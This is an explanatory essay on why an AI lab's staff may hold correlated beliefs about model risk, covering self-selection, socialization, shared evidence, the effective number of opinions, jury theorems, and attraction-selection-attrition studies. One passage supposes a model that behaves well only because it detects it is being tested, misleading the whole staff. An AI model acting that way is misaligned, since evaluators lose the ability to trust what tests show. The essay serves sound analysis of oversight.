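# Self-Selection and Shared Worldview among AI Lab Staff as Sources of Correlated Belief about Risk

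## What does it mean for an AI lab's staff to hold correlated beliefs?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Its staff hold correlated beliefs about risk when a shared cause tends to make their judgments wrong in the same direction. Asking many of them then provides little more information than asking a few. The cause might be an outlook that drew people to the company, years spent among like-minded colleagues, or reliance on the same test results.

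Correlated beliefs among staff matter in practice because frontier labs largely judge the risks of their own models. A lab's employees run most of the tests before a release, decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and write the system card and the risk report, which give the developer's own assessment of a model's dangers. Outside testers can examine only what the company gives them. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, a leading public body for assessing AI risk.

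Suppose a lab asks twenty employees whether a new model is safe enough to release, and all twenty say yes. What should an outsider infer from this if they know nothing about the model and have no reason to think anyone is lying?

If twenty employees all tell a stranger that a model is safe, how much their agreement should persuade the stranger depends on how they reached their answers. Suppose each employee approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and the stranger starts from even odds. One yes raises the odds that the model is safe to three to one. If the employees investigated the model separately, by different methods, and their errors are independent, the stranger can multiply twenty such ratios together, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one. If all twenty instead read the results of a single test suite, which passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, their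 answers together provide no more evidence than one answer. The odds are then three to one, a 75% chance that the model is safe.

The figures are only illustrative, but the difference can arise without anyone being careless or dishonest. Its size depends on the effective number of opinions, which is the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the correlated ones. That number is twenty with separate investigations and one with the single suite, and a real lab presumably falls somewhere in between.

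### Agreement and correlated error

Agreement is not a defect in itself. Twenty people who read the same thermometer will report the same temperature, and they agree for a good reason unless the thermometer is broken. Twenty people who each read their own thermometer would mostly agree too, because the thermometers all measure the same air.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, argue that competent people's opinions ought to be correlated, because the truth influences all of them. The useful test is therefore whether one person's opinion still helps to predict another's once the truth is known. In their example, sunny weather makes every juror in a trial think better of the defendant. An observer who already knows whether the defendant is guilty can still learn something about one juror's vote from another's, because the other vote is a clue to the weather.

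Good evidence can also correlate people's errors when it misleads, just as irrelevant influences such as sunshine can. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. If the jurors' errors were independent, those ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh. But the observer will suspect that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too.

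Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if its members are better than chance and independent of one another. Dietrich and List prove that when jurors share evidence, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority instead approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Similarly, averaging many people's readings of a faulty thermometer reduces the effect of their misreadings but not the thermometer's own error. This is a shared error, the part of a group's mistake that all its members have in common.

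Everyone at a lab consults the same evaluations, monitoring data and internal research. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, the results may mislead the whole staff at once, however able they are. An outside panel that relied on the same results could be misled in the same way.

### Three causes of agreement

Staff may agree because similar people joined the lab (selection), because working there changed their views (influence), or because they have all seen the same evidence (common evidence). *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the difference with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Two friends, Ian and Joey, might both jump because Joey's example inspired Ian, which is influence. They might have become friends through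 a love of thrills that also makes both of them jump, which is selection. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, and correctly conclude from the same evidence that jumping is safer than staying.

Selection can give a lab's staff similar beliefs about risk without anyone planning it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an action that has a 10% chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that chance vary, and the company hires those who consider it low enough to accept. Suppose, for example, that the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so their average is correct. If only people with estimates below 8% join, the average inside the company is 4%, even though everyone there is sincere. The same thing happens without any hiring policy if applicants sort themselves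 this way. The bias can also run in the other direction, since a lab known for talking about danger may attract people who overestimate it.

Socialization influences staff after they arrive, as they take on the beliefs and norms of the workplace. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote before starting, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that the company might be something of an echo chamber and that "people in general are quite epistemically permeable". Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but declined to promise never to move closer to colleagues' views, since there might be good reason to. An outsider cannot easily tell whether someone whose views change in this way has conformed or learned something.

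Staff may agree because they share evidence that outsiders lack. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), whose reporters had spoken with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that it would be reckless not to take the insiders' warnings seriously, since they see models before the public does. It also concedes that readers cannot validate the warnings. Someone who cannot see the evidence has to look for other signs of what produced the agreement, and four groups of people can supply them.

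| If the agreement comes from | Newcomers | Long-serving staff | Leavers | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | hold the belief before their first day | hold it about as firmly as newcomers, with fewer dissenters because the unconvinced have left | often disagreed well before they left | tend to disagree, even with the same evidence |
| Influence | arrive with mixed views and drift toward their colleagues | hold it most uniformly | drift away once they keep other company | tend to disagree, even with the same evidence |
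| Common evidence | change their minds when they gain access to internal results | differ by what they have seen more than by years of service | keep the belief until their knowledge is out of date | come to agree once they see the same evidence |

Newcomers provide the best evidence of selection because they have not had time to absorb a group's views. Much research has found economics students to be less generous than other students. Espín and co-authors surveyed more than 500 students and found signs of both selection and later influence. Economics students described themselves as more self-interested than students in other majors, both in their first year and later, which suggests selection. But only the older economics students were more likely than students in other majors to expect people to refuse work when unemployment benefits rise. Espín and co-authors attribute this belief to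 "indoctrination", but the students might equally have learned it from good evidence, and comparing year groups cannot settle which explanation is right. Staff at an AI lab could similarly bring their values with them and acquire their estimates of risk there.

Comparing newcomers with veterans can also mislead because, if dissenters keep leaving, the veterans will look more uniform even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time. In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) tracked University of Washington students' donations and microeconomics training, and found a selection effect among economics majors. At a lab, researchers could question recruits before they join and again some years later, including those who have since left.

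Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers generally cannot tell whether close colleagues influence each other's opinions just by tracking those opinions over time. Suppose an unmeasured trait, such as faith in technical solutions, makes two people likely to work together and also shapes what they think. One colleague's opinion in spring then helps to predict the other's in autumn, even if neither influences the other, because the spring opinion is evidence of a trait that the other, as a close colleague, is likely to share. To isolate influence, researchers have to measure enough of the trait to account for its effect on either the opinions or the working ties, or make strong assumptions about how it operates.

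The same ambiguity affects the evidence on AI. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior people may be more concerned because they see more. They may also have spent longer among worried colleagues, or have joined when worry was the main reason to apply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying AI safety may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to study it.

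Critics outside the labs are also self-selected, because a researcher who thinks the labs are reckless is unlikely to apply to one. Outsiders are therefore not a neutral control group. Their disagreement with staff is most informative when they have seen the same evidence and nobody chose them for their opinions.

### A small risk and a manageable one

People in the field often express their view of the danger as a p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) run up to 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put it at 10–20% and called all such numbers "gut feeling". Some people count only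 extinction as doom, while others include a collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a lab researcher may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas the public interprets it like the odds of a plane crash. Two colleagues who give the same number may therefore hold different beliefs about the risk.

Several people at Anthropic have said that the danger from AI is large. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low". His two statements are compatible because the first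 concerns systems that may follow and the second concerns today's. An employee could say yes to the release in the example above and still expect disaster later.

Such people might share a manageability belief, which is the belief that the people building advanced AI can keep its dangers acceptable, however large those dangers are. This differs from a low estimate of the risk, and the two may be common at different companies. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan quotes Coxon's view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the risks but race ahead because they think no rival would be as responsible. This is one departing employee's account, but a survey that asked only for p(doom) would miss half of the contrast he draws, because it would not measure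 the manageability belief.

Someone worried about AI may join a lab because they estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe if it stays at the frontier and a 23% chance if it drops out. Their decision depends on the three-point difference rather than on the 20%. Colleagues could disagree widely about the total risk and still make the same mistake about that difference.

Carlsmith thinks that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and joined Anthropic partly because a world without the company seemed worse, though Carlsmith admitted to being less certain of this than would be comfortable. Carlsmith also wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for reducing the risk to a level that a prudent civilization would accept. Hubinger likewise said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staff can believe that a lab improves the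 odds without believing that it can make them acceptable, so evidence that they hold the first belief does not establish that they hold the second. Staff also differ in how worried they are. Carlsmith, for example, expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic.

A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. These beliefs can be checked against each other without knowing how dangerous AI is. If staff at two labs each think their lab is the more responsible of the two, at least one group is mistaken, and its members share the mistake. The argument is weaker if both groups are comparing their labs with a more careless third company, since both may then be right.

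Correlated beliefs do not imply bad faith. People who join a lab to reduce a danger, listen to able colleagues and read the test results honestly can still all be wrong, though they may also be right. The questions are how far the agreement of a lab's staff should persuade someone who does not already share their view, and whether selection, influence or common evidence explains most of that agreement. The answers may vary from lab to lab, and much of the public reporting covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

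## How much information is lost when colleagues err together?

A short calculation turns the correlation between colleagues' errors into an effective number of opinions.

### Averaging correlated estimates

Suppose n employees each estimate how many of 100 dangerous requests a new model will answer instead of refusing. Each estimate is the true number plus an error. Assume that each employee's errors average zero over many such questions, that all the errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and that any two employees' errors have the same correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

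The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of the sum includes each person's own variance, which comes to nσ² in all. It also includes a term of ρσ² for every ordered pair of different people, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. The variance of the average is therefore

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

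With independent errors, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers need it because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so interviewing everyone on one street yields less information than interviewing the same number of people spread across the country.

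The variance of the average also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding people shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves ρσ², which comes from the shared error, unchanged. The group's effective number therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 20 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Ceiling for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | none |
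| 0.01 | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between two colleagues' errors, which would be hard to notice, removes nine-tenths of the information in a group of 1,000. If each employee is typically off by 10 requests, the average of 1,000 independent estimates is typically off by 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, it is off by about 5.5, and hiring more people would barely improve it. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found more generally that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

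*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine AI models that labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that allows for this variation gave almost the same effective number, 2.16. The figure cannot be applied to people judging risk, because it comes from AI models labelling text.

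### A few outsiders against many colleagues

If the errors of AI lab staff have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 1,000 staff opinions is only as reliable as the average of 3.3 independent ones. The average of five independent outsiders is then more reliable, provided that each outsider is as accurate as each employee. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 staff are equivalent to 9.9 independent people, and their average is more reliable than that of the five outsiders.

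Outsiders may well be less accurate, since they see less of the model. If each outsider's error variance is twice an employee's, the five count as only 2.5 employee-quality opinions, fewer than 3.3. They break even when their error variance is about 1.5 times an employee's. The outsiders must also be independent of one another. If five critics share a worldview and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 2.3 opinions even if each is as accurate as an employee.

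However, an outside reviewer can be useful without being better than the staff. If the outsiders' errors are independent of the staff's, the two groups' effective numbers can be added when each group is weighted by its reliability. Five outsiders, each with twice a staff member's error variance, would then raise the total from 3.3 to 5.8, while another 1,000 employees would raise it by less than 0.01.

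A group can have a low effective number and still be well informed. Suppose ten employees each run a separate test of a model, and each test has an error variance of 100. The average of the ten results has a variance of 10. If the employees share their results and all adopt this average, their errors become identical, and the effective number falls from ten to one. No information is lost, because each employee's opinion now has a variance of 10 and is worth ten of the original ones. An outsider would be overconfident if they counted ten separate opinions, but too sceptical if they treated the group as a single ordinary tester.

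The effective number compares a group only with one of its own members, not with outsiders. If a lab's staff agree because they have pooled good evidence, one employee may deserve more trust than several independent critics, even though asking a second employee would add little.

### Majority votes

Many safety decisions have a yes-or-no answer, which makes them closer to a vote than to an average. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the best case, in which voters are competent and independent. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, about 61 of them are right on average, and the number typically varies by about five. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, so it is right about 98% of the time.

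Suppose that half the time all 101 voters ignore their own judgment and follow a single cue, such as a benchmark score, which is right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time. But the majority is right 98% of the time when voters use their own judgment and only 60% when they follow the cue, so on average it is right 79% of the time. With a million voters, that average would be 80%.

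The correlation between any two voters' errors in this example is 0.5, so by the formula for averages the 101 voters count as only two independent voters. But their majority is about as accurate as that of 15 independent voters. The two numbers differ because a majority vote depends only on which side wins, while an average also depends on how far off people are. An effective number therefore describes a particular way of combining opinions and doesn't directly measure a committee's reliability.

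Political scientists and philosophers have reworked Condorcet's theorem to allow for dependence between votes. An early example is Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991, published as a journal article in 1992). According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), Ladha proved new jury theorems that considerably weaken the independence assumption.

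Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The advisers can still err together because they share misleading data about the banks. They may also interpret the data with the same theory, for example that the prices of certain credit default swaps (a form of insurance against default) are only weakly correlated. Secret ballots or separate interviews at a lab would not remove either cause.

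In such cases a large group can do worse than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and that each adviser is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. A single adviser is then right on 74% of all problems. A very large group is right on only 50%, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong on every difficult problem. A group of 1,001 is right on about 63%.

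This result depends on the example's balance of easy problems, on which people do far better than chance, and difficult ones, on which they do only slightly worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if people tend to be competent. By this they mean that, for any margin, people beat chance by that margin at least as often as they fall short of it by the same margin. Even then, accuracy approaches a limit, as Dietrich and List found for shared evidence and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also notes. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the majority of a huge group is right 80% of the time.

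Correlation also makes unanimous error much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 21 million questions. The simulation gives each adviser a hidden score that determines whether their answer is right. When the correlation between these scores is 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and when it is 0.5, about once in 67. Unanimity would still be evidence for the answer given.

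### Does diversity matter as much as ability?

If shared error is the problem, an obvious remedy is to consult people who think differently. The economist Scott Page has made the best-known mathematical case for doing so. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, presents an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates.

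Each person's error is the error of the group's average plus that person's difference from that average. These differences sum to zero, so the cross terms disappear when the errors are squared and averaged. The average squared error therefore equals the squared error of the group's average plus the average squared difference from it.

Suppose the model in the earlier example will answer 20 of the 100 dangerous requests it receives. Three panels of three reviewers estimate how many it will answer.

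| Panel | Estimates | Average squared individual error | Variance of the estimates | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10, 16, 25 | 47 | 38 | 9 |
| Like-minded and wrong | 12, 13, 14 | 49.7 | 0.7 | 49 |
| Like-minded and right | 19, 20, 21 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The members of the mixed panel are individually about as inaccurate as those of the like-minded panel that is wrong, but their errors partly cancel, so their average is off by only 3 instead of 7. Page gives a real example in which seven analysts predicted the order of the first dozen picks in the 2005 NFL draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9. The squared error of their average prediction was the difference, 34.4, which was lower than any single analyst's.

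Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability because both terms have equal weight in the equation. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that the two terms play asymmetric roles. The table helps show why. If the reviewer who guessed 25 had guessed 60, the panel would have been much more diverse, but its average would have been off by almost 9 instead of 3. Changing an estimate changes both terms, so seeking out unusual opinions isn't enough to add diversity while holding individual accuracy fixed. The roles also differ because perfect individual accuracy guarantees a perfect average, which no amount of disagreement can do.

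Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a stronger claim, that "diversity trumps ability". Part of the evidence is a computer simulation that places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a search rule made up of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its current point, it checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped.

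With step lengths of up to 12, groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. They also offer a theorem to explain this.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It depends on drawing unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson illustrates this with six distinct solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly contain all six. In 10,000 throws the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it, and by assumption they do no better than one copy. The theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer and that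 no single solver always does, so the mixed group wins. This result has no bearing on hiring, because employers do not choose from many identical copies of each candidate.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but rejected the explanation. Groups with maximum diversity on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random group, which suggested to Thompson that randomness explained the results.

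Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend part of the original result. In their replication, random groups beat the best performers on 97.6% of 1,000 random arrangements of values, which they call landscapes. They attribute this to the random groups' wider range of step lengths, because groups designed to cover as many step lengths as possible did even better. But they found that a solver's success on one random landscape did not predict its success on another, so the "best" solvers were merely lucky. When they made neighbouring points more similar, skill carried over between landscapes, and once the landscapes were smooth enough, the best performers won by a small margin. Random groups won again when the solvers had a larger choice of step lengths.

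*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when. It would therefore be unwise to base a case for hiring dissenters at AI labs on these models. They also assume that everyone can recognize a better answer once someone finds it. This holds when staff look for ways to make an AI model misbehave, because anyone can check whether an attack works. But colleagues estimating the chance of a catastrophe cannot check whether a new estimate is better than the old one, so Page's identity is more relevant to that task. It favours people who are both well informed and different from one another.

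### Why the correlation at a lab is unknown

The correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 used above are only illustrations, and nobody knows the true figure for a frontier lab. Calculating it requires knowing people's errors, and therefore the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, counts errors by comparing each judge's votes with trusted labels. A survey of a lab's staff can show how closely their answers agree, but not how much of that agreement is shared error.

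The two like-minded panels in the table have exactly the same spread in their estimates, yet one panel is right and the other is off by 7. By the earlier formula, the expected variance of a large group's answers is about (1 − ρ)σ². A narrow spread could therefore mean that σ² is small and everyone is accurate, or that ρ is close to 1 and everyone makes the same mistake. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that social influence can amplify correlated errors, so colleagues' answers may converge without becoming more accurate.

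A survey's margin of error does not reveal a shared bias either. In the earlier example of selective hiring, a survey of 1,000 employees would put a true risk of 10% at about 4%, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points. The margin measures only how much the average might vary between samples of the same staff, and it would shrink further as the company hired more people with the same bias.

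Researchers could estimate ρ from resolved questions, but they would need a fair number. If two employees answered 30 questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.60. Including more employees would help, but each question provides only one instance of their shared error.

There are few such questions about catastrophic risk. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction after the event, and a year without a catastrophe is compatible with both a 1% and a 10% annual risk. Labs could instead ask staff to predict things that resolve within months, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard or how a model will score on an unseen test. But staff's errors might not be equally correlated on the two kinds of question. Frequent feedback could make their errors on benchmark scores small and nearly independent, while leaving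 a shared belief that the risk is manageable untested. It is equally possible that colleagues who follow the same trends make similar mistakes about benchmarks but think independently about catastrophe.

An outsider who does not know the correlation ρ can still conclude that, unless it is close to zero, it matters little whether 100 or 1,000 employees of a lab endorse a judgment. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 employees count as 9.2 independent opinions and 1,000 count as 9.9.

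## How do joining, hiring and leaving make an organization's members more alike?

The people who work for an organization are not a random sample of those who could, so colleagues can share an error before they meet. The best-known theory of how they come to resemble one another is the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model. According to Jackson and Chung's *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008), Schneider argued in 1987 that people's attributes are the fundamental determinant of how an organization behaves.

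### The attraction-selection-attrition model

Schneider saw an organization's goals as its founder's personality put into practice. Three processes then fill the organization with people whom those goals suit. People apply to employers they expect to fit in with (attraction). Employers prefer applicants who resemble the current staff (selection). Recruits who turn out to fit badly leave (attrition). Those who remain give the organization its reputation and interview the next applicants, so the cycle repeats. Unlike socialization, this process doesn't require anyone to change their personality or their mind.

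AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a guide to the theory, gives the example of a start-up founded by engineers who love risk. Similar engineers apply, interview well because they sound like the team, and stay because they enjoy the informal culture. Cautious recruits feel out of place and leave within a year. Five years later the company needs careful operators and cannot understand why it fails to recruit them.

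Weak effects at each step can add up to a strong one. Suppose half the people in a talent pool are bold and half are cautious. If bold people are 1.5 times as likely to apply, they make up 60% of applicants. If bold applicants are also 1.5 times as likely to be hired, they make up 69% of recruits, and if bold recruits are 1.5 times as likely to stay, they end up as 77% of the staff. According to Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, Schneider and his co-authors predicted that such uniformity would eventually harm organizations by making them ingrown and resistant to change.

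Giberson (2020), in *Embedding Leader Traits*, tested whether employees resemble their leaders. The heads of 32 mostly small organizations, 18 of them founders, completed questionnaires on personality and values, as did 467 employees they had helped select. On average, a leader's profile correlated at 0.48 with the average profile of their employees, and the correlation was positive in 29 organizations. Some of this match probably reflects what most people have in common, since a leader and a stranger may both value kindness above power. The evidence for individual traits and values was weaker. More agreeable leaders had more agreeable employees, with a correlation of 0.34, but Giberson found no significant relationship for the other four personality traits. Four of the ten values showed some relationship, the strongest being benevolence, at 0.43. The leaders also recruited the participants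 themselves, and may have approached employees they got on with.

### How alike do colleagues become?

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) reported the first large test of the model, using data on about 13,000 managers from 142 US organizations. The managers had taken the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a four-scale personality questionnaire, while attending leadership courses. Their personalities differed between organizations more than chance would explain. Organizations accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries.

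Those two figures come from *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, which repeated the test on 2,745 managers from 165 organizations across Europe and found much smaller effects. On each of the four scales, organizations accounted for 0.3% to 4.1% of the variance, while differences between individuals accounted for more than 92%. Managers in the same organization were significantly more alike than chance would predict in over a third of organizations on two of the scales, but in only about a tenth on the other two.

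The American figure of 24% combines all four scales, so it differs less from the European results than it appears to. If Schneider and colleagues used a common method, multiplying the shares of variance that organizations left unexplained on each scale, organizations would need to explain only about 7% of the variance per scale to reach 24%. The 16% that remained after allowing for industry would require about 4% per scale, and that 4% is close to the top of the European range.

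Even an effect of 4% would matter if beliefs about risk clustered to the same degree. The share of variance that lies between organizations equals the correlation between two members of the same organization. If all the differences between people's risk estimates were error, a share of 4% would mean that colleagues' errors had a correlation of 0.04. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, a group of colleagues, however large, would then count as at most 25 independent people. At the bottom of the European range, the maximum would be about 300.

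A survey at a single moment cannot show whether an organization is becoming more uniform. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) points out that differences between organizations also don't prove that people within each one are alike. Two firms' staff might differ greatly on average even if both firms employ a wide range of people. The study therefore followed employees over time. According to Temple University's Fox School of Business, it covered three South Korean firms, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, and checked whether the standard deviations of personality traits shrank.

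Oh and colleagues found that staff became more alike, to varying degrees and most clearly in extraversion. Selection by the employer contributed most to the similarity within each firm, while attraction contributed most to the differences between firms. If AI labs work the same way, hiring decisions do more than a lab's reputation among applicants to make its staff alike, but reputation does more to make its staff differ from those of other labs. The study covered only three firms, too few to establish a general pattern, and none was an AI lab.

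The evidence that leaving makes the remaining staff more alike is mixed. In *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, Bretz and Dreher (1990) analysed records on 529 managers and professionals whom a multinational oil company hired between 1964 and 1966 and tested on ten personality traits soon after they arrived. Fifteen years later, 174 of them were still there, and they were about as varied as the original group on all ten traits. The standard deviation for sociability, for example, was 4.87 in the original group and 4.84 among those who stayed. Bretz and Dreher calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explained just 1% of the variance, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

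People may be more likely to leave over differences their colleagues can see. Billsberry describes research by Jackson and co-authors on 93 top management teams at American banks and financial companies. Executives were more likely to leave the more they differed from the rest of their team in characteristics such as age, education and military experience.

People's occupation may matter more than their organization. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organizations. The link between personality and intention to leave varied with both organization and occupation, and occupation could compensate for a poor fit with the organization. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* notes that occupation had a larger effect on personality than organization did in this study.

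Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, found all the expected processes in a representative survey of German workers from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities entered similar occupations, those who differed from others in their occupation were more likely to leave, and those who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. But the effects were tiny. On a scale of personality difference from 0 to 90, pairs of people who both stayed in an occupation between 2005 and 2009 started out 22.85 points apart on average, compared with 22.90 for pairs in which one person left.

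If the same is true of beliefs about AI, much of the similarity among a lab's staff may come from their profession. Researchers at rival labs would then share many errors, and a lab that hired from its competitors would gain less independence than it might hope.

### Sorting by values and politics

Nearly all this research measures personality, which is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI risk. Two equally extraverted engineers can disagree about whether a model is safe. Bretz and Dreher suggested studying attitudes, values and interests instead. They expected sorting to be easier to find on characteristics that a person and an organization can both have. For example, a company can be committed to building advanced AI, and applicants can agree or disagree with that aim, whereas a company cannot be extraverted in the way a person can.

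Billsberry tested whether 621 applicants to nine utility companies in the United Kingdom had applied to companies that shared their values. The applicants' values matched the companies', but the match disappeared once Billsberry compared the applicants with other people looking for the same type of work. They seemed to be choosing an occupation more than an employer. This result may not apply to AI labs, since presumably few people choose between utility companies on ideological grounds.

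Employers sort people by political belief in Brazil, where researchers can match workers and business owners to their party membership. Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2025), in *Politics at Work*, found that owners are considerably more likely to employ members of their own party. This is partly because political and social networks overlap, so owners know more people who share their party. In a 2022 draft covering 2002 to 2019, Colonnelli and colleagues reported that sorting by party was stronger than sorting by gender or race, and was increasing while the other two were declining.

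Colonnelli and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which owners rated invented résumés with political clues. The owners preferred candidates from their own party to otherwise identical candidates from another. An early version of the study, by Teso, Colonnelli and Pinho Neto, attributes the sorting mainly to owners' preferences rather than to workers' wish to work with fellow party members. This is consistent with the importance of selection in the Korean firms and of founders in Schneider's theory. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *Politics at Work*, adds that workers who share the owner's party earn more and are promoted faster despite being less qualified, and that firms with more political sorting grow less than comparable firms.

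The Brazilian research shows that people can sort by belief even when the belief has little to do with the job. Beliefs about AI risk are closely related to work at an AI lab, so sorting by them might be stronger. But an interviewer may be less able to detect an applicant's estimate of the risk than a party allegiance, and a lab short of engineers may not care about either.

### A model of joining

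A simple model can show how much sorting by belief would distort a lab's collective estimate of risk. Suppose each potential employee of a lab estimates the probability that the lab's work will cause a catastrophe, and joins only if that estimate is below some threshold, which either the candidate or the interviewers may apply.

The model uses log-odds because people's estimates of small probabilities tend to differ by multiples. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, so a 10% risk has odds of 1/9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or about −2.2 for a 10% risk. Log-odds in the talent pool are assumed to follow a normal distribution centred on −2.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the pool have estimates between 4% and 23%.

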